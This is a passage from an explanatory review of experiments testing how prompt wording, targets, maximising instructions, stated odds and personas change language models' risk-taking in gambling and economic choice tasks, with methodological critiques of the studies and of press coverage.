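# How prompt wording changes the decisions language models make in gambling and economic choice tasks

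## The tasks, the terms, and three ways a prompt can change a choice

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a continuation of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Since about 2022, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have tested these models with experiments first designed for people. They describe a bet, a card game or a division of money, ask the model to choose, and record the answer. Much of this work compares prompts that differ by only a few words. Sometimes the choices stay the same, and sometimes one added line changes them a lot. It is hard to tell whether the words changed the model's goal, its information about the bet, or only the difficulty of the arithmetic. This matters because people now let models make financial decisions for them. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic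 Preferences of Language Models*, point out that nobody can spell out their preferences in advance for every decision they delegate, so the model falls back on its own default attitude to risk.

The early experiments used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave it a dozen classic puzzles, more than 13,000 hypothetical gambles, and a game whose odds it had to learn from outcomes. On the gambles, only the largest of the four GPT-3 versions did better than chance, though still worse than people. It also showed three of six biases known from human gamblers. Trivial edits to a prompt could make it answer incorrectly. In a well-known puzzle about which cards to turn over, it answered correctly when the cards were listed as A, K, 4, 7 but incorrectly when they were listed as 4, 7, A, K.

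Economists proposed a different use for language models. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) suggested them as cheap stand-ins for human subjects, and ran sharing games and fairness surveys on GPT-3. In their February 2026 revision, they moved those results to an appendix, called the models behind them "woefully out-of-date" and repeated the experiments on later ones. Psychologists have also taken up the stand-in idea. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) rewrote 160 human experiments as plain text and trained a language model on the ten million choices that about 60,000 people had made in them, so that it could predict what people would choose. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models newer than GPT-3 and found that those trained in mathematical reasoning hardly react to the order of the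 options, while ordinary chat models still do.

### The tasks

The simplest task is a single choice between a gamble and a sure amount. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses between 5 tokens for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing. Tokens are a made-up currency with no value outside the game. The researchers then repeat the choice with the sure amount raised to 6 tokens, then 7, and so on up to 15.

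In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) give each model $100 to play a slot machine and ask it each round whether to bet or stop. A bet wins 30% of the time and pays back three times the stake. The prompt lists earlier wins and losses, so it grows as the game goes on. The game ends when the model stops or runs out of money, and the bankruptcy rate is the share of games in which it runs out.

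In other tasks the prompt never gives the odds, and the model has to learn them from feedback. The standard example is the bandit task, named after the one-armed bandit. Binz and Schulz used a version with two options. GPT-3 first saw four outcomes that the experimenters had picked, sometimes three from one option and only one from the other, and then made either one or six choices. With one choice left, it makes sense to exploit, which means taking the option that has given higher rewards so far. With six left, it can be better to explore, which means trying the less familiar option early in case it gives higher rewards. People explore more when more choices remain, but GPT-3 did not, although it lost less reward to bad choices than people did over the whole experiment.

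In games between players, a choice also affects someone else's payoff. In the dictator game, one player alone decides what each player gets. Horton and colleagues give an example with two fixed divisions: "Left" pays the other player 400 and the decider 600, while "Right" pays the other player 700 and the decider 300. The decider doesn't have to predict what the other player will do, only decide how much each payoff matters.

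The prisoner's dilemma does require a guess about the other side. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two players who care only about their own points each get 1 when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. The game is also textbook material, so a model may simply remember the answer. Horton and colleagues compare this to a student who has memorised the solution for the exam and is lost once the payoffs change.

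### Expected value and attitudes to risk

The expected value of an option is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A 50% chance of 20 tokens is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. Each dollar bet on the slot machine has an average net return of 0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10, so a $10 bet costs a dollar on average. Because stopping costs nothing, a player who went by expected value would stop before the first bet.

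A chooser who goes by expected value alone is risk-neutral. Offered a sure amount instead of the token gamble, this chooser turns down 9 tokens, accepts 11, and is indifferent at 10. A risk-averse chooser accepts some sure amounts below 10, giving up expected value for safety. A risk-seeking chooser turns down some sure amounts above 10, giving up expected value for a chance at more. None of these attitudes is a mistake in itself. By the same standard, betting on the slot machine is risk-seeking if the prompt gives the odds, but many versions of the experiment leave them out.

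The certainty equivalent puts a number on the attitude. It is the sure amount at which a chooser is as likely to take it as to take the gamble. Someone with a certainty equivalent of 7 tokens will pay 3 tokens, on average, to be rid of the uncertainty. To estimate it, Mikaelson and colleagues record how often a model takes each sure amount *x* and fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

Pr(sure | *x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁*x*))

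The curve passes 50% where β₀ + β₁*x* = 0, so the certainty equivalent is −β₀/β₁. Because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens, a model that chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but accepts a sure 10 produces a curve that crosses 50% about halfway between them. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore count a fitted value of 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, although the arithmetic would suggest 10.

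A certainty equivalent also does not show why someone prefers a safe option. A person who takes a small sure sum over a chance at a large one may dislike risk, or may just have little use for the larger sum. Mikaelson and colleagues do not try to separate these explanations, though they argue that the simplest interpretation of a model that maximises the expected number of tokens is that it is risk-neutral.

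### Why a model's choice is a probability

Give a model the same prompt twice and it may answer differently. It writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time, and before each step it computes a score for every item in its vocabulary. A formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws the next item at random. For an item *i* with score *u*ᵢ, Buchanan and Foster write it as

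P(*i*) = e^(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(*u*ⱼ/τ)

The temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. Suppose "A" and "B" are the only possible answers and "A" scores one point higher. The model answers "A" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. As the temperature nears zero, that share approaches 100%.

So the model's "choice" is a probability, which researchers usually estimate by running the same prompt many times. Binz and Schulz set the temperature to 0, which yields the same answer each time but does not show how close the options were in probability. Later studies tend to use temperature 1. Ge and colleagues repeat each prompt 10 times, Mikaelson and colleagues repeat it 50 times for each sure amount, and Horton and colleagues play each dictator game 100 times.

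These counts matter when a study compares two wordings. If a model's true rate of gambling is 70%, an estimate from *n* runs has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*), which is about 14 percentage points for 10 runs, 6 for 50 and a little under 5 for 100. A rise from six gambles in ten runs to eight in ten could easily be choice noise, the variation in answers when the same model gets the same prompt again. Small samples matter less when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, or when a study averages over many prompts. Ge and colleagues report that increasing the runs from 10 to 50 made little difference to their results.

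For open-weight models, whose internal computations anyone can inspect, Buchanan and Foster require a single-letter reply and read the model's scores for "A" and "B" instead of sampling repeated replies. For closed models, they use repeated samples. Reading the scores this way does not work for a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Chance affects every word of its reasoning, so two runs can reach different answers. A conversational model, trained mainly to reply directly, often does no such reasoning before choosing unless the experimenter asks for it.

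### Three kinds of wording change

Studies often use the word "framing" for almost any edit to a prompt. That lumps together changes with quite different implications.

An equivalent rewording leaves every option, probability, payoff and stated aim the same. In the token gamble, for instance, Mikaelson and colleagues replace "50% chance of receiving 20 Tokens" with "5 in 10 times you receive 20 Tokens", which is the same bet. If the model then gambles more often, by more than choice noise would explain, no single attitude to risk accounts for both sets of answers. This inconsistency is usually called a framing effect.

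Added information gives the model a fact about the task that it could not know before. The basic slot-machine prompt of Lee and colleagues gives neither the odds nor the payout, but some versions add the line "Win rate: 30%". A model that bets without this line and stops with it is not being inconsistent, because it has learned something about the machine. The win rate alone still doesn't determine whether betting is profitable. At a threefold payout, the player loses ten cents per dollar bet on average, while at a fourfold payout the player gains twenty.

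A prompt can change the model's aim. Lee and colleagues do this with the line "First, set a target amount yourself, and make decisions based on that target." Taken literally, an instruction like this can make a bet that loses money on average the right choice. A player who has $100 and cares only about reaching $200 can't get there by stopping, but a single $50 bet has a 30% chance of getting there.

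Horton and colleagues change the aim more bluntly in the dictator game, with lines such as "You only care about your own payoff" and "You only care about the total payoff of both players". The own-payoff line favours Left, which gives the decider 600. The total-payoff line favours neither division, since both add up to 1,000, but it would favour Right if Right paid the other player 900 instead of 700. A model that switched between Left and Right as these lines changed would be following instructions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the two other models in the 2026 revision mostly followed them.

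So only an equivalent rewording can show that a model is inconsistent, and real prompts do not always fit neatly into one category. Mikaelson and colleagues class the line "YOUR goal is to maximize YOUR Tokens" as a rewording that leaves the content unchanged. But in their basic prompt they ask only which option is better for the model, and a risk-averse chooser could reasonably answer that the safe one is. The added line rules out that answer, so it belongs with the prompts that change the model's aim.

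A prompt can also give a model information by implication. In a simulated hiring task by Horton and colleagues, a model chose between applicants for a dishwashing job before and after a $15 minimum wage took effect. The minimum wage had a larger effect when the prompt also stated a reference wage of $12. They suggest that, without a stated figure, the model may infer a going rate from the wages applicants ask for, so changing those wages also changes the inferred rate. The word "casino" in a slot-machine prompt could convey information in the same way, since casino machines are known for losing players money.

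Any of these edits may also change task difficulty, meaning how hard it is for the model to work out which option best serves the stated aim. An equivalent rewording can make simple odds harder to understand by stating them in convoluted prose. Adding both the win rate and the payout lets the model do one line of arithmetic instead of guessing. A target can make the calculation much harder, because the model must now work out its chance of reaching $200 before going broke, over a series of bets whose sizes it hasn't yet decided. A harder calculation may change the model's answers even if its attitude to risk stays the same.

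Experiments with people show that difficulty with a calculation can easily look like an attitude to risk. The economist Ryan Oprea, whose study Horton and colleagues extend to language models, showed people 100 closed boxes, some holding $25 and the rest nothing. In one condition, people received the contents of a random box, which is an ordinary gamble. In the other, they received the average of all 100 boxes, which involves no risk. If ten boxes hold money, for example, the payment is exactly $2.50. People misvalued the riskless version in much the same pattern as the gamble. Oprea concludes that the pattern comes from the effort of the calculation, but critics reply that the participants misread the instructions and thought they were still gambling. Mikaelson and colleagues report something similar in older OpenAI models, which came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure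 amounts together or wrote out their reasoning first. Both conditions make the expected value easier to compute and compare without changing the bet.

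## Asking a model to set a target, or to maximise, in gambling games

Lee and colleagues had models play a slot machine on which players lose money on average, and varied what the prompt asked for and who decided the size of the bet. They released the paper in September 2025 and have since revised it heavily for NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference. The revision adds a second game, a menu of investments, which gives a cleaner test of two kinds of instruction. A target instruction tells the model to set its own target amount and base its decisions on it, while a maximising instruction tells it to maximise its reward or final balance.

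### The slot machine

Every game starts with $100. In half of the games each bet is fixed at $10, and in the other half the model picks any whole-dollar amount from $5 to $100. The prompt can include any combination of five optional lines, which makes 32 prompts. One line is the target instruction ("set a target amount yourself") and another is the maximising instruction. Two more state the payout and the win rate. The fifth hints at a hidden pattern, although the machine has none. Each model played 3,200 games, 50 for each combination of prompt and betting rule.

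The experiments used six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Haiku, and two small open-weight models, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B. As of late 2026, all six are small, old or both, so their results may not carry over to newer models. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models were insensitive to whether a choice was worded as gains or losses. That finding may not extend to targets, because a target changes the model's aim, while gain and loss wordings describe the same choice.

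The table gives bankruptcy rates in the slot machine, averaged over all 32 prompts. Its last column shows how much the target instruction added to the bankruptcy rate in the investment game.

| Model | Slot machine, fixed $10 bets | Slot machine, free bets | Investment game, change with target instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | +33.4 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | +27.4 points |
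| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | +16.2 points |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | +21.0 points |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | +3.7 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | +0.3 points |

All six models went bankrupt more often when they could choose the bet. The odds alone explain part of this increase. A player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and the chance of losing the first ten in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, while a player who stakes the whole $100 at once has a 70% chance of going bankrupt. Of Gemini's 769 bankruptcies when it could choose the bet, 320 came from a single large first bet.

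The wider range of bets does not fully explain the bankruptcies, though. In a follow-up with LLaMA, Lee and colleagues capped the bet at $70. The model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to pick one stake and keep it, and in 85% when it could pick a new stake every round. After a first loss, it bet again less than half the time with a single stake, but always did so when it could change the stake.

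To describe the betting itself, they track the share of its balance that the model stakes in round *t*, written *r*ₜ. Betting aggression is the average of *r*ₜ, and extreme betting is the share of rounds in which *r*ₜ is at least one half. Loss chasing is the average, over all rounds that end in a loss and lead to another decision, of

max(0, (*r*ₜ₊₁ − *r*ₜ) / *r*ₜ)

This last measure rises after a loss even if the player bets the same amount again. Someone who bets $10 from $100, loses, and bets another $10 has gone from staking 10% of the balance to 11.1%, an increase of 11%. The increase after a single loss in the fixed-bet games was close to that, at 10%. With free bets it was 58%, so most of that increase came from larger bets rather than the smaller balance. Players with free bets also raised their share by 28% after a single win, so they were not only chasing losses.

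These averages mix prompts with and without a target. A smaller test on Gemma measures the effect of the target instruction alone, at a single decision in the slot machine game. Adding the instruction cut how often Gemma stopped from 64% to 6% and raised the average share of its balance that it staked from 5% to 22%. Each figure comes from only 50 decisions, but the gap is far too large to be random variation in its choices.

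### The investment menu

In the investment game, the model chooses each round between a safe exit and three gambles. All three gambles lose money on average (10% of the stake in the runs with the open-weight models), but they differ in variance, or how widely their outcomes spread around that average. The gambles with the highest and lowest variance have the same expected loss. A player who considers only expected value would exit immediately and, if forced to gamble, would have no preference between those two.

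Lee and colleagues used four prompts here: a baseline alone, and the baseline with the target instruction, the maximising instruction, or both. They tested each prompt with fixed and free investments and with four limits on the amount, from $10 to $70. Each model played 50 games for every combination, for a total of 2,400 games per prompt across the six models.

The bankruptcy rate was 18.6–18.8% with the baseline and maximising prompts, and 35.7–35.8% with the two prompts that included a target. The target instruction nearly doubled the rate, while the maximising instruction made almost no difference, either alone or combined with a target. The investment limit mattered more than the target. When the investment was fixed at the limit, the bankruptcy rate rose from 5.8% at $10 to 46.5% at $70.

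The average combines different effects across models. For the four closed models, which are available only through their makers' services, the target instruction added 24.5 percentage points. For LLaMA and Gemma together it added 2.0, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 4.1, so the true effect on those two could be zero. Gemma's bankruptcy rate in the investment game did not change, but the same kind of instruction made it almost never quit the slot machine. The investment result alone therefore doesn't show that Gemma is insensitive to targets.

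The target also changed which gamble the models took. At baseline, they preferred the lowest-variance one. The highest-variance gamble made up 26–32% of choices without a target and 38–42% with one, and its share rose in five of the six models. It loses no more on average than the lowest-variance gamble, but it raises the chance of going broke.

### What each instruction implies for a player who can do the sums

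Because the slot machine keeps ten cents of each dollar staked on average, any strategy at all has

expected final balance = $100 − 0.10 × (expected total amount staked)

A player who wants the highest expected final balance should therefore stake nothing, so an economist would read the instruction to maximise as an instruction to stop betting.

There are two complications. First, the instruction does not contain the word "expected", so a model could read "maximise" as a call to aim for the largest possible balance, which only betting can produce. Second, the basic slot-machine prompt leaves out the odds, and a player could not learn them quickly enough by playing. With a threefold payout, the machine breaks even at a win rate of one third, and the true rate is 30%. After about 190 rounds, the standard error of the observed win rate is still as large as the gap between those two rates. A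 player would have to rely on knowing that people usually lose money on slot machines.

A target above the current balance makes betting the right choice, because a player who has $100 and needs $200 can't get there by stopping. But in a losing game, the expected final balance cannot exceed the starting $100. It is also at least *p* × *T*, where *p* is the chance of reaching a target *T*, so *p* can be no higher than 100/*T*. That is 50% for a target of $200 and 20% for a target of $500. A player who stops only on reaching $200 or going broke will therefore go broke at least half the time. The 36% bankruptcy rate in the investment game is lower than that, so it is not especially high by comparison.

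Large bets are also the sensible way to reach a target. A player who bets $10 at a time until reaching $200 or going broke succeeds about 26% of the time. A bolder player, who stakes just enough to reach $200 with one win, or everything if that isn't enough, succeeds about 45% of the time, because the money is wagered fewer times. The same reasoning favours high-variance gambles when the size of the investment is capped. So a competent player who had accepted a high target would also show two of the signs that Lee and colleagues count as gambling-like, extreme bets and a preference for high variance.

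The models' bets were also poorly suited to reaching a target. In the free-bet slot games, average bets ran from $10.80 for GPT-4.1-mini to $44.80 for Gemini, and only Gemini's came near the $50 that would double the money in one win. A long series of medium bets loses more on average than stopping, and it reaches $200 less often than a few large bets would. The bet averages cover all 32 prompts, including the half with no target, so they do not show how a model bets once it has set a target.

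A target usually means something not yet reached, and that meaning is enough to make a model more likely to bet. A model could follow the instruction to the letter by setting a target it had already reached, such as $100, and stopping, but few people would use the word that way.

Lee and colleagues instead explain the difference by autonomy. They find that models take more risk when they set their own goal than when they are given one, and suggest that freedom of choice goes together with risk-seeking. But the two instructions also differ in the kind of goal. The self-set goal is a threshold, while the given goal is to make as much money as possible, and stopping at $100 is a failure only under the threshold. Comparing "set your own target" with "your target is $200" would isolate autonomy, but neither game includes that pair.

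The September 2025 version does print a goal line of the second kind, "Your explicit goal is to double your initial funds to $200," and reports that the goal component raised risk. But it is unclear which wording GPT-4o-mini was given, because in a reply quoted elsewhere in that version, the model has $260 and sets itself a target of $400. The result therefore may not show that a target raises risk no matter who sets it.

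### Targets that moved

A target could still limit risk if the models stopped playing once they reached it, for example after doubling their money, but quite often they raised the target instead. Lee and colleagues call the share of games in which this happens the moving-target rate. In the investment game, it was 48–50% with the target instruction and 11–17% without it.

How often models raise their target depends on what counts as a target. The broad count includes phrases such as "reach $150", so it includes targets even in games where the prompt didn't ask for one. A stricter count includes only goals that the model states outright. By that count, models raised their target in 25–37% of games when asked to set one, and in about zero when not asked. The comparison with zero is not very informative, because a model that never names a target cannot raise it, and for the open-weight models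 the figure without the instruction is zero by construction.

In round 7 of one investment game, GPT-4o-mini had $200, twice its starting money, and wrote "I would aim for a target of at least $500". In another game, after a loss left it with $70, it set a target of $100 to recover its starting money. Claude-3.5-Haiku, down to $66 in round 10 with a $10 limit on each investment, set a target of "at least $100 by the end of the game" and calculated that it needed $34 more.

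A target doesn't limit a player's gambling if the player raises it after reaching it. A player who reaches a $200 target and then raises it to $500 has at most a 40% chance of reaching the new one. In the four closed models, the target instruction led to more raised targets even when Lee and colleagues counted only increases made after the balance had reached the old target. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the models were not pursuing one fixed aim.

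The prompt format may explain some of this. In the slot-machine template of the September 2025 version, the optional lines come before a base prompt that the program updates every round. The model therefore receives the request to set a target every round, with a new balance each time. Setting a new target somewhat above the current balance is a fairly literal way to comply. If the investment prompts work the same way, a fairer test would ask the model for a target once, before the first round, and repeat its answer in later prompts.

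The wording of the replies changed along with the bets. Lee and colleagues searched the slot-machine replies for phrases about winning money back, and for all six models found them in more games with the target instruction than without it. When they counted only decisions made right after a loss, they found the increase in four of the six. Language matching a separate word list was also more common with a target in every model, with increases ranging from 3 percentage points for LLaMA to 42 for GPT-4.1-mini. That list was based on ideas in questionnaires for human gamblers and left out phrases that a model could have picked up from the instruction itself. No human raters have validated these keyword rules, and a longer game gives a model more chances to write any given phrase.

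### Why "maximise" mattered in one game and not the other

The maximising instruction was associated with more risk-taking in the slot machine game, but it had no effect on bankruptcy in the investment game. In Lee and colleagues' regression on the free-bet slot games of LLaMA and Gemma, the target instruction raised the share of the balance staked by about 5.0 percentage points, and the maximising instruction raised it by about 5.6. Both instructions were also associated with more bankruptcies, with similar coefficients (0.53 and 0.47). Because the regression covers only two models, the researchers trust the direction of the bankruptcy coefficients but not their size. On average across all six models, the maximising instruction also raised bankruptcy and the total amount bet.

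According to the paper's abstract, setting a goal has a stronger effect than an instruction to maximise rewards. That is clearly true in the investment game, but in the slot machine the two instructions raised LLaMA's and Gemma's bets about equally. These are also the two models whose bankruptcies barely changed under the target instruction in the investment game. For them, the choice of game seems to matter more than the choice of instruction.

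Lee and colleagues did not test what causes the difference, but the designs of the experiments may explain some of it. The regression covers only games where the model chose how much to bet, so a model that took "maximise" as encouragement could stake its whole balance. The investment figures combine chosen and fixed amounts, and no limit was above $70. The slot-machine prompts also included other lines. In the September 2025 version, the combination of the maximising instruction and the payout line was among the riskiest for GPT-4o-mini, with bankruptcy in 25% of games. A reminder that wins pay triple may strengthen the effect of the maximising instruction.

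A player who understood the odds and followed the instruction to maximise would stop at once and never go bankrupt, but models did not do this in either game. In the investment game, they went bankrupt in nearly 19% of games whether or not they had been asked to maximise. They may have interpreted "maximise" differently, or not worked out that every gamble loses money on average. Spelling out the rational answer in the prompt does reduce betting in the models that gambled most, so at least part of the problem is that they fail to work it out themselves.

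### From counting prompt lines to the word "addiction"

In September 2025, Lee and colleagues argued that the bankruptcy rate depended largely on how many optional lines a prompt contained. The rate rose with that number, with correlations of 0.975 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.994 for Gemini. They suggested that extra lines might increase the model's cognitive load and lead it to use cruder rules, such as betting more or chasing losses.

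The revised version keeps this pattern as a supporting result. With free bets, the pooled bankruptcy rate across four models was 11.5% with no optional prompt lines and 16.3% with one. It rose to about 25%, 33% and 44% with two, three and four lines, and to 59.0% with all five.

But a steady rise of this kind is weak evidence that the number of lines itself matters. The experiment includes every combination of the five lines, so the target instruction appears in one-fifth of the one-line prompts, two-fifths of the two-line prompts, and so on up to the prompt with all five. If the target instruction were the only line with any effect, and it added 47.5 points to the bankruptcy rate, the average would still rise by a constant 9.5 points with each added line. The actual increases get larger towards the end, so the lines may reinforce one another, but the curve would bend in much the same way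 if each line independently multiplied the odds of bankruptcy. The revised version's focus on particular lines is the better reading of the data.

The two versions also report different bankruptcy rates for LLaMA. In the earlier version, it went bankrupt in 211 of 6,400 slot-machine games, or 3.3%. In the current version, it went bankrupt in about 36%, averaged over fixed and free bets. The earlier base prompt stated the win rate and the payout, and asked for "rational and strategic" decisions. The current basic prompt gives no odds. That may account for some of the tenfold difference, but other details of the runs could have changed too. Either way, a model's bankruptcy rate in this game depends on the whole prompt and cannot be quoted without it.

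Newspapers covered the September version. Ynetnews added the word "real" in its headline, *Top AI models show signs of real gambling addiction, mimicking human behavior*, and said that in a virtual casino the models "lose control—just like people do". The article called them four of the world's leading models, though two were "mini" versions of larger ones. Its list also split Claude-3.5-Haiku into two models and left out GPT-4.1-mini. A shorter item from WDEF, *Study Finds Popular AI Bots Show Signs Of Gambling Addiction*, took the sentence "a win could help recover some of the losses", which GPT-4o-mini wrote just before betting its last $80, as a sign of compulsion. WDEF also quoted a more careful remark that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, had made to Newsweek: "They're not people, but they also don't behave like simple machines."

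The journalists' strong reading had a basis in the September version, which concluded that AI systems "have developed human-like addiction mechanisms at the neural level". In the current version, Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only for behaviour. They write that the term is not a claim that a model feels craving or withdrawal, and they leave aside suffering and moral status. They also describe the evidence from reading the models' internal states as correlational, although adding a pattern derived from a model's own high bets did change how much it bet.

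Even the behavioural comparison has a weak point, because a model that keeps betting to reach its target looks the same in the record whether it is acting from compulsion or following the prompt. The clinical signs used in the comparison include raising one's goals during play and continuing in order to win money back. People who do these things usually do them despite wanting to stop. The prompts gave the models no such wish, and in half of the slot-machine games the prompt also asked the model to set a target and decide by it.

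### Casting the model as rich or poor

A prompt can also suggest an aim by telling the model who it is. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) gave GPT-4.1 one of three identities (rich, middle-income or poor) and had it play a slot machine for up to 50 rounds. Each round, the model could stop or bet any amount, without being shown the odds. There were three machines, and each paid double the stake on a win. The first had a 50% chance of a win, so the model would break even on average. The second had a 35% chance, for an average loss of 30 cents per dollar. The third started at 40% and rose by five percentage points after each loss, up to 80%, so patient play could be profitable.

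Each identity played 150 sessions. The rounds in the table include the final decision to stop.

| Identity | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds | Average risk rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk" | 1.1 | 17.5 |
| Middle-income | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk" | 7.8 | 40.2 |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation" | 37.4 | 63.4 |

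The rich player rarely bet. It made 166 decisions in 150 sessions, so it can have placed only 16 bets, which averaged about $100, or 1% of its balance. The poor player's bets averaged $6.74, the smallest amount in dollars but 13.5% of its starting balance. More than half of its sessions ran the full 50 rounds. Every session by a poor or middle-income player lasted longer than the longest session by a rich one.

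Dubedy interprets this as the model behaving as prospect theory predicts without being told to. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the theory in 1979. It holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when they are above it and seek risk when they are below it. On this interpretation, the poor player is below its reference point and gambles to catch up.

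The goals in the prompts are a much simpler explanation. One player was told to avoid unnecessary risk and left, while another was told to take calculated risks and stayed. Dubedy correctly replies that the prompt did not specify how long to play or how often to label its strategy risk-seeking, which the poor player did in about 85% of rounds. But the instruction could still have caused both behaviours without specifying numbers. The poor player also had not lost anything when the game began, so placing it "behind" some reference point assumes something about how the model understood poverty.

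The starting balances also differ by a factor of 200, which Dubedy lists as a limitation. A $50 balance naturally leads to small bets, which make long sessions possible. Dubedy also grants that the model may be completing a stereotype of rich and poor people, and that the two accounts are hard to distinguish with these data. Giving all three identities the same $500 and the same goal would isolate the effect of identity. On the break-even machine, playing 50 rounds costs nothing on average, so long sessions there involve accepting risk but not giving up expected value.

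## Whether stating the odds or the rational answer changes the betting

A model may keep betting on a machine that loses money on average because it hasn't recognized that the machine loses money, or because it is aiming for something other than the highest average winnings, such as a $200 target it has set. If it has only missed the losses, it should stop once the prompt gives the odds or says outright that stopping is best, but neither statement gives it a reason to stop if it is trying to reach $200.

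The investment game rules out part of the second explanation. Every prompt in that game lists each option's odds and payouts. One gamble, for instance, has a 50% chance of returning 1.8 times the investment and a 50% chance of returning nothing, so it pays back 90 cents per dollar on average. The models had these numbers with and without the target instruction but went bankrupt almost twice as often with it, so missing odds can't explain the difference.

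Many replies from the two GPT models were cut off by the length limit before they reached a decision, and the software then took the last option and amount mentioned. Lee and colleagues checked the result on Claude-3.5-Haiku and Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose replies were complete. Bankruptcy in those two models rose from 34.2% at baseline to 52.8% with the target instruction, so the effect does not depend on the cut-off replies. However, those replies might have affected the size of the increases in the GPT models, which were among the largest. In the GPT replies that stated a decision, the highest-variance gamble made up only 5.5% of choices at baseline and 19.6% with a target, far below its shares in the full GPT data.

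### Prompts that state the payout and the win rate

On the slot machine, three-quarters of the prompts leave out the payout, the win rate or both. A prompt with both lines contains everything a player needs to work out the loss of ten cents per dollar. For four of their six models, Lee and colleagues compared free-bet games under these prompts with all the other free-bet games. Bankruptcy was more common with both odds lines in every model:

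| Model | Both odds lines | One or neither |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.2% | 20.0% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 32.2% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.5% | 4.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 79.0% | 70.1% |

Lee and colleagues attribute this to the length of the prompts. Bankruptcy rises with the number of optional lines, and prompts with both odds lines have 3.5 optional lines on average, compared with 2.2 for the rest. When they compared only prompts with the same number of lines, the difference reversed, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. The next table pools the four models. Its last two columns show the average number of goal lines (the target instruction and the maximising instruction) per prompt in each group.

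| Optional lines | Bankruptcy, both odds lines | Bankruptcy, other prompts | Goal lines, both odds lines | Goal lines, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0% | 25.6% | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 27.7% | 35.9% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 42.0% | 46.8% | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The last two columns show that the matched comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the odds. The two-line prompt that states both odds has no goal line, while seven of the nine other two-line prompts contain a target or maximising instruction. The lower bankruptcy rate may therefore come entirely from the missing goal lines. If the odds lines raised bankruptcy a little and the goal lines raised it a lot, the prompt with both odds would still show a lower bankruptcy rate than the others.

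The first comparison does not have this problem. Each of the eight combinations of the other three optional lines appears in four versions: with no odds line, with the payout, with the win rate, and with both. The target instruction is therefore equally common in both columns of the first table, and prompts with both odds lines are longer only by those two lines. Bankruptcy was more common when both lines were included, either because of their content or just because of the extra text.

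Two narrower comparisons also show more bankruptcy with the odds lines. The four models went bankrupt in 20.0% of games when the two odds lines were the only optional lines in the prompt, and in 11.5% when there were no optional lines. With 200 games in each condition, that difference is a little over twice its standard error. When the prompt included the other three optional lines, the models went bankrupt in 46.8% of games with one odds line and 59.0% with both. Lee and colleagues conclude that the odds lines are associated with less bankruptcy among prompts of equal length, but the better-controlled comparisons suggest that adding the lines increased it.

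The most important comparison is between prompts that state only the payout and prompts that also state the win rate, because a player needs both to calculate the expected return. If adding the win rate reduces bankruptcy while the other three lines stay the same, the information helped. The payout line alone may encourage risk-taking, and Lee and colleagues list it among the lines that tended to raise risk in the closed models. Their released game records should be enough for this comparison. Testing whether extra text by itself affects betting would require new games that replace an odds line with a harmless one, such as a line about the machine's colour.

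### A payout line with two readings

The odds may also have failed to help because the payout line is ambiguous: "When you win, you receive 3.0 times your bet amount." In the game, a winning $10 bet returns $30 including the stake, for a profit of $20. But a player could take the line to mean $30 on top of the returned stake. The player would then gain 20 cents per dollar bet on average (0.3 × 3 − 0.7) instead of losing 10 cents.

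On that reading, the machine has a positive expected return, so a player who maximises expected value should keep playing. The game history shows the correct payout after the first win, when a $10 bet takes the balance from $100 to $120, but a model has to notice this and correct its calculation. How often models made this mistake is unknown. A line such as "a winning $10 bet adds $20 to your balance" would remove the ambiguity.

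A similar error affected another control experiment. Lee and colleagues put a short worked example of a game in the prompt, in which the player either bet cautiously or raised the stakes. Both examples overstated the balance after a win by one stake, giving the figure expected under the profitable reading. With free bets, Gemini went bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the escalating one. The error was $20 in the cautious example and $40 in the escalating one, so Gemini may have responded partly to an exaggerated picture of how well large bets pay. None of the other five combinations of closed model and betting rule showed a clear difference. LLaMA went bankrupt in about 82% of free-bet games with either example, so imitation can't explain much of its betting.

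### Whether the models can do the arithmetic
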